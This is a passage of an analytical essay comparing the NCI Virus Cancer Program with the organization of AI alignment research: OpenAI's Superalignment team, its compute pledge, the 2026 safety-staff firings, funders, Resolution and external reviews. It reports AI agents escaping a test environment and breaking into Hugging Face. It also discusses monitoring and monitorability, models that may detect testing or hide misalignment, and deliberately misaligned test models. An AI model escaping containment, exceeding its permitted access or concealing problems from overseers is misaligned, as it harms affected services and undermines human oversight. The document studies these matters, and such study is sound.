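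Program scientists also helped overturn the original assumption. They found mutants of Rous's chicken virus that made cells cancerous at 34 degrees Celsius but not at 41, though they multiplied at both. Whatever made the cells cancerous was therefore separate from what the virus needed to reproduce, and further work traced it to a single gene. Robert Huebner and George Todaro, two of the program's leaders, proposed that ordinary cells carry cancer genes, or oncogenes, which radiation, chemicals or aging can switch on. Huebner thought some of these genes had come from viruses. Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus later showed that these genes are a normal part of our chromosomes.

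Scheffler and Aviles (2022), in *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory*, argue that the program led directly to this reversal, whereas historians had usually described the oncogene theory as a break with research on cancer viruses. Their argument seems well supported, since the program's leaders proposed an early version of the theory and the program's laboratories did some of the relevant work.

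### Closed contracting and the Zinder review

Most biomedical scientists in the United States worked on grants. They proposed their own projects, and panels of other scientists chose which to fund. The virus program used contracts, which let NCI decide what work it wanted and who should do it. Contracts made sense for buying mice or purified virus, but NCI also used them for open-ended research.

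Wade found that outside scientists had little say. On one review panel, members often received the paperwork on the morning of the meeting. An abstention counted as a vote in favor, and anyone who voted against a contract had to explain why in writing. Of the nine members of Huebner's panel, five held contracts from his part of the program, one held a contract from another part, and two worked for NCI. Wade counted only the ninth, Wallace Rowe of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, as independent.

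In 1973 the National Cancer Advisory Board asked the geneticist Norton Zinder to lead a review. His nine-member committee, which included Rowe, met contractors, NCI staff and the working groups that judged contracts. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* describes the committee's March 1974 findings. Until June 1973, contractors had often sat on the committees that reviewed their own contracts. Renewal was "almost automatic", which the committee thought partly explained the poor quality of some of the research. It concluded that the program's targets had become fuzzy as its funding grew, and that the program seemed to have become "an end in itself".

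The committee also thought too few scientists benefited. In fiscal 1972 the program awarded 131 contracts worth $42 million, an average of about $320,000 each, while NCI's virology grants outside the program averaged $70,000. Some highly qualified scientists could not get certain materials only because they did not belong to the program.

But the committee did not want to abolish the program or cut NCI's spending on virology. It called the scientific rationale for studying viruses in human cancer "well founded" and said viruses probably caused some human cancers. It wanted NCI to keep an integrated program and go on supplying standard materials, but to end every existing contract within three years and let all scientists compete for the money. It also wanted outsiders to make up more than half of each working group. The board agreed and appointed members to oversee the changes.

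John Moloney, who ran the program, continued to defend its work, and The Cancer Letter used his words in the headline of *Virus Cancer Program Includes "Some Of The Best Basic Research Anywhere"* (1976). It also reported that he had convinced most of the advisory board of the program's value and that only the cancer researcher Philippe Shubik dissented. According to Baker, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, said in 1982 that the program's failure was an "unfair public misconception". Baker also quotes scientists who say that the program's work on viruses and genes helped researchers recognize and study the virus that causes AIDS.

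Nobody knows whether grants would have achieved as much. One of Wade's anonymous sources thought they could have done the same work for between a sixth and a tenth of the cost, while Huebner claimed that the program made discoveries come 10 to 20 times faster. Neither side had a way to measure the difference, and both had a stake in the answer, since the critics worked in a field that competed for the money and Huebner was spending it. Scheffler, who has less at stake, thinks the links between retroviruses and the genetics of cancer would probably have taken quite a while longer to emerge without NCI. That seems plausible, but it can't be tested.

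### Direction, review and timing

The program looked more centrally directed than it was. Wade describes two camps, one around Huebner and Todaro and the other under the administrators, that shared little except supplies. Moloney was formally in charge, but several of Wade's sources said he couldn't control Huebner. Active scientists in the program regarded the planning charts as "a harmless absurdity", much as Polaris engineers regarded PERT. In an interview published by NIH, NCI's parent agency, one recruit remembered driving to Huebner's ranch on July 4, 1968, and listening to him talk for about seven hours about what the program had to do. Huebner's enthusiasm probably influenced more of the research than the decision points did.

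It would therefore be unfair to blame the missed goal on systems planning alone. But the case does show a danger in giving a research leader as much power as Groves had. Huebner, Todaro and a third branch chief, Robert Manaker, each controlled at least as much money as NIH's entire virology review panel, and a virologist under contract warned of "an incredible fiasco" if their judgment proved wrong. Huebner and Todaro happened to back the oncogene theory, which was closer to the truth than the program's original assumption, but a leader with the same power and a worse theory could have wasted far more.

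Closed review probably explains much of the program's poor work, and it kept useful materials from good scientists. It explains less about why the program missed its goal. Zinder's committee, which had no reason to flatter NCI, still believed ten years into the program that viruses probably caused some human cancers. Researchers later confirmed this by tying hepatitis B to liver cancer and papillomaviruses to other cancers. The planners were even right that a virus could cause human leukemia, since Robert Gallo's group at NCI found one soon after the program ended. But that virus causes only a rare form of the disease, so it could not support a plan to prevent leukemia in general.

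The main problem seems to have been timing. In 1964 nobody could reliably detect the viruses the program was looking for, and the tools Bishop and Varmus later needed didn't yet exist. A smaller program might have spent its first years on better methods and on Miller's evidence from patients, and put off vaccine production until it had a virus to use. But it would probably have had trouble getting $10 million from Congress, because NCI won that money partly by offering hope of preventing a lethal disease.

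The program's critics and defenders agreed that the virus supplies were valuable. Wade praised the decision to mass-produce viruses before researchers demanded them, and Zinder's committee wanted the service to continue. This was also the work NCI could plan most easily, because a manager can specify a batch of purified mouse virus, test it and reject it if it fails. NCI had no comparable standard for a human cancer virus, and Wade suggested that closer coordination could at least have set minimum criteria for announcing that one had been found.

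## OpenAI's Superalignment team as a crash program inside a company

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It created a team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and a co-founder, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, and pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. The team lasted ten months and was probably the closest that alignment research inside a company has come to a crash program.

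### The plan for an automated researcher

The plan was meant to address a weakness in how companies train AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. This works only when people can tell which answers are good. If a model wrote a million lines of code, nobody could check them all, and the training might reward code that only looked right.

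In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Leike planned to build an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work, rather than try to solve this problem for superintelligence directly.

The team first had to make the automated researcher trustworthy. To train it, they would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, for example by pointing out a bug that a human reviewer had missed. They would also study how a model trained on tasks people can check behaves on tasks they can't. To check the result, they would search automatically for bad behavior and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings. They would also train some misaligned models on purpose to see whether their methods detected the misalignment. Missile engineers had similarly tested components until they broke,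 but an advanced AI, unlike a missile component, might realize that it is being tested.

OpenAI defined success as including evidence and arguments that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers, but it did not specify what evidence would be enough. NCI never set even that much of a standard for a human cancer virus.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed the money and attention but could not see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier. Anyone who relies on an AI to solve alignment must already have some reason to trust that AI. Leike answered, in an interview that summer, that people only need to align the next generation of models, which is much easier than aligning a vastly superior one. The new models could then help align their successors.

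The plan's success depends on how reliable each step is. If each of ten steps has an independent 95 percent chance of going right, all ten go right about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). The odds improve if researchers can detect and repeat a bad step, and worsen if a misaligned model can hide the problem from them.

### What the team published

The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, December 2023), tested a small version of the problem. Nobody could yet study people supervising a superhuman AI, so the researchers had a weak AI supervise a stronger one. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2, mistakes included, and measured how much of GPT-4's ability survived:

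share of gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (best possible score − supervisor's score).

The best possible score is the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student scores 75 percent and the best possible score is 90 percent, the student has recovered half the gap between 60 and 90.

With an extra training term that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which shows that a model can outperform the weaker model supervising it. Results were much poorer on predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to how companies train models. The researchers also warned that human errors might be easier for a future AI to imitate than GPT-2's were for GPT-4.

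In June 2024, shortly after the team ended, OpenAI published two more papers on parts of the plan. One described CriticGPT, a model that helps people find bugs in code. The other used a method called a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million patterns, some of which people could interpret. This research was useful but still a long way from an automated alignment researcher. Since the team had worked for only ten of its 48 months, we can't conclude much from this about whether the plan would have succeeded.

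### What 20 percent meant

OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured "to date", over four years. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). But a source told Fortune (2024) that the team never learned how to calculate its share. It could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth.

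The differences are large. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power a year in July 2023 and its total then doubled every year. The team's share of the company's total would be:

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 in the last year | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

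Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never got close to 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Instead, it drew on the company's regular computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. A team member quoted by OODA Loop said OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised amount. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

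Most of these sources are anonymous, and some may be the same people. But Leike also wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, so the shortage seems well established. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke its promise. The pledge was so vague that even 1 percent a year could have been consistent with the last reading in the table, so the team had nothing it could enforce.

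OpenAI maintained that it was keeping the commitment. In the summer of 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the commitment as at least 20 percent of computing power for safety efforts across the entire company. The announcement partly supports this reading, since OpenAI had expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had also described the new team's work as additional to its work on the safety of existing products, so counting all safety work toward the 20 percent made the promise much easier to keep.

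### How the team ended

In November 2023 Sutskever joined other board members in removing Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat. Goldman (2024) writes that Sutskever then seemed to disappear, and that many people wondered whether OpenAI had forced him out. He and Leike resigned in May 2024.

Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

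Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival AI company, as did John Schulman, the OpenAI cofounder who had taken over alignment research after Leike left. By August 2024, several others from OpenAI's safety teams had left, including Collin Burns, first author of the paper on weak supervisors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April, told Fortune in August that nearly half of the staff working on long-term risks had left. Kokotajlo was an OpenAI critic, but the named departures make his estimate credible.

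### The team compared with a program office

| Feature | What OpenAI promised | What the team got |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Four years | Ten months |
| Goal | Solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence | The same goal, with no agreed test of success |
| Budget control | 20 percent of the computing power secured by July 2023 | A share of a budget that others reset every quarter |
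| Priority over rival work | A place as the "chief basic research bet" | No reported power to overrule other teams |
| Sponsor | A founder and chief scientist as co-leader | A sponsor who lost most of his influence within five months |

The deadline and the goal were the easiest for OpenAI to provide, because neither took resources from the rest of the company. Budget and priority were harder. Groves could move an order ahead of others when it was delaying the bomb, while Leike apparently had to ask for computing power and accept the answer. The people who decided also needed the same chips to run the company's products.

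The team's loss of its sponsor may have mattered most. Polaris had Raborn to protect it, and Apollo had Webb and Kennedy. Sutskever was supposed to protect the team within OpenAI, but in November 2023 he tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as CEO. After that, OpenAI might not have kept even a precise pledge to the team.

The Superalignment team's history suggests that a company will find it hard to sustain a crash program when the work competes with its products and depends on one executive's standing, though this is evidence from only one company in an exceptionally turbulent year. It was not a fair test of whether a crash program can solve alignment.

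### Safety staff after Superalignment

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganized its safety work since then, whereas Polaris had long-serving directors. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after advising it on its readiness for powerful AI, and the company broke up its AGI Readiness team that month. Mission Alignment, a small group created in September 2024, lasted until early 2026. These changes don't prove that the company did less safety research, since people can continue their work in another group.

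The board's oversight of safety became more formal. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company's Safety and Security Committee became an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon. Altman, an original member, left the committee. It can delay the release of a model.

When OpenAI later became a public benefit corporation, state attorneys general required its directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, reports the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026). In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, joined the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. The foundation also expected him to strengthen the safety committee's work. But according to the critical *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), only two of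 the foundation's 11 directors, Christiano and Kolter, do not also sit on the company's board.

These bodies resemble a change board more than a program office. They can stop something dangerous, but the power to delay a release does not give them researchers, chips or a plan for solving alignment.

Their limits became clearer in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this account from a letter by House Democrats, who cited the New York Times. If the report is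 accurate, people close to the problem had noticed it but could not get the company to slow down.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

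OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

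According to later reports, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety research group Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the suspected leak involved model designs. It adds that the firings followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, which may have made the company quicker to suspect its staff.

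Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts online. They believe they stayed within their job mandates when dealing with outsiders. Korbak said that OpenAI blamed the way he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's written reasoning and spot trouble. According to the letter, senior leaders knew of this work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

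Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Nobody outside the company can yet tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the letter does not address the Signal messages. Both sides could be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to improve safety. In an earlier case, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team in 2024 for alleged leaking. By his account, reported in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, the main official reason was a memo he had shared with outside researchers after removing the confidential parts.

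The dispute shows a practical difficulty with concentrating talent inside a company. At Los Alamos, Groves could put most of the scientists who needed to talk behind one fence. OpenAI's safety researchers need to talk to people at METR, Redwood and rival companies, so the company's secrecy rules divide the group doing the work. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside organizations, which would serve a purpose much like that of Apollo's interface documents.

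They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it has not. On November 16 OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would begin assessing its models from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for employee discussions, disputes and publication. But outside assessors don't necessarily make it safer for an employee to object, and according to the letter, the firings had already made former colleagues afraid to speak.

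### The case for putting alignment work in product teams

OpenAI's decision in 2024 to spread alignment work across its research groups is defensible, because a separate team may study old or simplified models while another group builds the systems people will use. Researchers who work alongside that group can see a new problem early and change the training before release. Korbak, for example, helped investigate why monitorability had fallen in OpenAI's newest models, which would have been very hard for an outsider to do.

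Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best example. Christiano did foundational work on it while leading alignment research at OpenAI, and Leike worked on InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which used it. A method from alignment research became a standard part of the product because the two groups worked closely together.

Safety work attached to a product may also get resources more easily. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and introduced monitoring that added about 20 percent to computing costs. The monitoring is a running cost, not a research budget, so it does not fulfill the 2023 pledge. But it suggests that OpenAI will spend heavily on safety when it can't otherwise use its models.

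But this spending came after an accident. Before it, employees had asked for better monitoring and were reportedly told that the models had to ship. A product team also has good reason to work on the next release rather than on the systems OpenAI created Superalignment to address, which may be several generations away.

A separate team could still work closely with the people building the models, as the Chicago scientists did with DuPont. A company could give an alignment team its own budget and the right to test every new model during training. But that right would be worth little if the people in charge of the release could suspend the testing whenever they were behind schedule.

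## Who does alignment research in 2026 and who directs it

Estimates of OpenAI's safety staff vary from about 15 people working on technical AI safety to about 200 working on safety of some kind. Differences this large make it hard to say how much of the field works for AI companies. It is easier to show that the work is scattered and that nobody directs it as a whole.

### Counting the researchers

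McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The technical figure covers alignment and related subjects such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Three years earlier, McAleese had estimated 300 people in technical work and 100 in the other group.

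McAleese listed the known organizations and made an intuitive guess at how many technical people each had, based on its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. By these estimates, UK AISI was the largest with 50, ahead of Anthropic with 40 and METR with 31. About three-quarters of the active organizations had ten people or fewer, and many of those were university groups around one professor. Google DeepMind had 30 people, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, which together with Anthropic makes 90 people at the big AI companies, or 15 percent of the total.

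The count probably misses many company staff. McAleese included only teams that work on safety full-time, so an engineer who spends two days a week on it doesn't appear. One reader replied that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that McAleese had raised the figures for past years since the 2022 version, and suggested that the new total might also be too low, by 50 to 100 percent.

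A newer count gives a much higher number for the companies. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) reported roughly 373 people working on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI. Mentat points out that nobody has defined what these people do, so the figure may include a good deal of work that isn't alignment research.

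If we replace McAleese's figures for the same companies with Olson's 373, the technical total rises to about 890 and the AI companies' share to 42 percent. This is only a rough upper estimate because it mixes two definitions, but even on this estimate most of the researchers work outside these companies. The field looks more corporate than it is because the companies have the strongest models and the computing power, which let their researchers do work that others can't.

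McAleese estimated that the number of technical safety researchers grew by 21 percent a year. That is probably too low, because the calculation assumes that each organization has always been its present size, which overstates headcounts in the early years. Growing from 300 people to 600 in three years requires a rate of 26 percent a year. A reader estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 percent, so safety researchers may be a shrinking share of the field even though their number is rising.

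### The Alignment Project

UK AISI, a research institute inside the British government, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research at other organisations. The project offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon, and introductions to private investors, according to the UK government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund started with £15 million and grew to £27 million as more partners joined.

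UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how it chose the first projects from more than 800 applications, which came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff judged each application on its relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and team, and shortlisted 101. They then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60.

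About one applicant in thirteen got funding. The first reading removed seven out of eight proposals, and most of those that reached the second stage got funding. An unusual idea was therefore most at risk at the first reading, when its author had the least chance to explain it. Judging feasibility also favors people who already know how they will do the work, though the innovation score may have balanced this.

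The winning projects are very different. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in ordinary language. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how the rules around an AI system shape its behavior, including what happens when its designers make it forget things. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. If the Stanford method fails, the economists' work is no less likely to succeed. The fund's projects are therefore closer to the independent routes in the arithmetic of parallel approaches than to the virus program's projects, which mostly depended on one assumption.

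UK AISI can stop funding a line of work by not renewing a grant. In describing the awards, it mentions no points at which it would stop a project early. That seems reasonable for grants this small, since even £1 million is less than 4 percent of the fund.

The companies help pay for the fund but don't run it. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the money, and its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the contribution does not influence which projects win. There is some overlap, since the fund's advisory board includes Bengio and Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, which makes the process much more open than the virus program's contracting. But in a field of several hundred people, it must be hard to find a qualified reviewer who doesn't know the applicants.

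### Resolution

Resolution concentrates its money in one organization. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, founded it in 2026 with members of Timaeus and of the institute's alignment team. Timaeus is a small nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn, and the alignment team had run the Alignment Project. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley, California.

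Resolution's founders want reasons to believe that a superintelligent system will be safe before anyone trains it. They think the companies' methods are mostly reactive and work on today's models but give little idea of when they will fail. One remedy is a better science of how training shapes a model. Another is a mathematical guarantee that, given enough time and data, a training method's chance of producing unsafe behavior falls to a tolerable level. Mathematicians have proved such guarantees for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution hopes to prove them under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can.

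The founders don't think any single approach is likely to work, so they plan to pursue several and combine them. One candidate is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a judge catch errors the judge would miss alone. Game theory might show that honest argument is the best strategy when both systems play perfectly. That result would be of little use if training never produced perfect play, but learning theory might show which strategies training does produce. The Manhattan Project combined its uranium plants in a similar way, but a proof and a training method are harder to combine, because alignment teams have no single measure, like the share of uranium-235, for judging what they can use from each other's work.

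A handful of research directors will choose their own staff and directions and report to Irving. This is much looser than a program office and resembles Johnson's description of how good research is usually organized. Irving could presumably end a failing line of work, but neither Resolution's launch plan nor its grant sets criteria for doing so. Resolution gets $108 million outright and another $52 million if it hires successfully and needs the computing power. Both conditions depend on how fast the organization grows, and it could meet them without learning anything about alignment.

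Writing good criteria would be hard because Resolution also counts discovering obstacles that show alignment is difficult as useful. A director whose approach has failed for two years may have found such an obstacle or may have had a poor idea. NCI's virus hunters had the same difficulty interpreting failure.

Resolution's approaches also share the assumption that most of its impact will come from automating research with AI. If the automation goes badly, all of them will move more slowly, however different their mathematics is.

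### The funder behind much of it

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, is providing all of Resolution's initial funding. The $160 million grant is more than four times the Alignment Project's total funding, and it was confirmed six weeks after the two sides first spoke.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its report *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Over two years, Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research's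 staff.

From the start, Coefficient Giving's grantees face almost none of the approvals that Schriever had to escape. Its staff also encourage organizations to ask for more money, and they try to create new organizations. Coefficient Giving offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder to Project Tailwind. The program's premise is that people who can lead an organization are scarcer than money.

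Funders probably have more influence over alignment research than anyone else outside the AI companies, but only over which projects start. A funder can pay for two groups whose work should fit together and suggest that they talk, but it cannot order an AI company to give either group access to a model or decide which of two training methods the company will use.

### How the companies direct their own work

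OpenAI thinks companies should do the work that needs the strongest models and a lot of computing power, and keep it close to building and releasing models. It thinks independent researchers should explore theories that may not fit any company's plans, partly because today's main methods may stop working. Resolution's founders agree about what the companies do but are more critical of it. They think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and that anyone who joins a company to try something different will get pulled into urgent work on the next model.

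OpenAI's document does not explain who decides how much computing power alignment researchers get. If the company still resets budgets every quarter, as it did for the Superalignment team, a researcher at a nonprofit with its own grant may be more certain of next year's computing budget than one at a company with a thousand times as many chips.

Authority over releases is more visible. OpenAI's safety committee can delay a release, and the company's Preparedness Framework sets out how it tests models for dangerous abilities. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August 2026 after a model reached the framework's "Critical" level, and that some business customers lost access in the middle of a task. If that is right, the framework can constrain OpenAI even when this costs the company money.

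Researchers also have informal power, because a company can't easily replace them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a rebellion at their companies. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over fears of human extinction, and that public concern surged in the following days as the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Robert Bacher had the same kind of leverage at Los Alamos. Researchers can use this leverage to stop something they object to, but it is poorly suited to deciding which experiment to run next.

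### AI systems as researchers

By 2026 AI systems were doing a good part of the work the Superalignment team had planned for its automated researcher. *Resolution* dates the change to late 2025, when coding agents became good enough to run experiments by themselves, and to the following months, when models began to produce new mathematics.

Resolution's founders think the remaining difficulty is judging which theorems are worth proving and which experiments would settle a question. When they announced the organization, they thought the best human researchers were still clearly better at this than AI systems. They expect people to work back and forth with AI systems on a growing body of theory, rather than leave the AI alone with a list of problems. Much of the work will be dull, such as writing better instructions for coding agents and having one company's model check the work of another's.

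Checking matters because an AI system can produce convincing mistakes faster than people can read them. Resolution wants to check results with both theory and experiment. Suppose AI systems propose 100 results, of which 10 are right, and experiments confirm all the right ones and catch 80 percent of the wrong ones. Then 18 wrong results remain, and only 36 percent of the remaining results are right. If a theoretical check independently catches 80 percent of the remaining errors, about 4 wrong results are left, and about 74 percent of the results are right.

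The improvement depends on the two checks failing in different ways. If one model both designed the experiment and wrote the proof, a single misunderstanding could get through both. Resolution's founders are not confident that automation will work in time, even if none of the AI systems is trying to deceive them.

The same tools help the companies build more capable models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions a recent outside report on how much Anthropic's use of AI has sped up its model development. Automation therefore helps alignment catch up only if it speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up everything else. That may be difficult, because a program's speed or a benchmark score is usually easier to check than a claim about how a future system will behave.

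### The nearest thing to configuration control

AI companies have several kinds of review that do part of a change board's job.

The companies' own safety frameworks come closest, because they set thresholds in advance and can delay a model that crosses one. But each company can rewrite its own framework. Voss reports that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more capable models, under competitive pressure. Apollo's contractors could not do this, because they did not control the rules for approving the changes they wanted.

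Outside reviewers can see more than they used to. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, and the companies approved which confidential facts the public report could include. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals instead of before each release. This is an advantage because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, and a review just before release would have come too late.

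Outside assessors have worked inside OpenAI since November, but their access is narrow. Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. According to NPR, if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the assessors from Apollo Research, the assessors have to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI redacts confidential material before the assessors publish.

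The US government has added some voluntary arrangements. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, describes one that lets companies submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a broader accord with President Trump. It had no dates at first, but on December 3 the companies agreed that by December 31 they would form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor the safety of their models. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that they set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

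Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline. Oddly, the deadline for auditors also comes before the one for standards, so an auditor hired in December may spend the first month deciding what to check. Each company also chooses its own auditor, who may hesitate to upset a client.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies are planning their own standards body, without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It could give auditors a common standard, but the companies would be writing the rules for their own audits.

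| Review | What it covers | Who can change the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | That company's models | The company |
| METR's cross-company report | Strongest internal models at four companies | METR and the companies taking part |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Selected models and training processes | Mostly OpenAI |
| Government testing | New models shortly before release | The White House, though companies can decline |
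| September 2026 accord | Safety teams, auditors, standards and board reviews | The administration and the six companies |

Some of these reviewers can find a problem and some can delay a model, but no outsider in the table can do both. The reviews also have no equivalent of Apollo's baseline. Apollo's boards could compare a new pump with an approved drawing, but a safety team has no complete description of how a model should behave and cannot list everything a new round of training has changed.

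### The four features in alignment research

| Feature | Inside single organizations | Across the field |
|---|---|---|
| Leader with authority | Irving at Resolution, chief executives at the companies | Nobody |
| Systems engineering | Companies fit training, testing and monitoring together for their own models | Few agreed ways to move outside research into company models |
| Configuration control | Safety frameworks and release reviews | Voluntary audits without common standards |
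| Concentrated talent | Company offices, Resolution in Berkeley | Dozens of small groups |

The companies have versions of all four features, but mainly for building AI. An alignment researcher at OpenAI works for a leader who has plenty of authority but also has to sell products. Irving, who leads Resolution, works only on alignment but has no authority over any company's models.

The gap in systems engineering may matter most in practice. Resolution's founders say that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their most advanced models. One reason is that companies keep some of their best models private for long periods and may refuse to share them with a group whose security is weak. Resolution hopes that a large organization can get more access because it can afford better security, but it would still have to negotiate with each company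 separately. A theorist with a promising training method has no obvious person to write to at these companies, whereas ESRO's project manager had a counterpart at NASA.

Distance slows research too. If superintelligence arrives in three years, two groups that exchange ideas every six months will have six chances to learn from each other, while people in one building who talk every week will have about 150. Resolution gives this as a main reason for being one organization, and Oppenheimer gathered the bomb designers at Los Alamos for the same reason.

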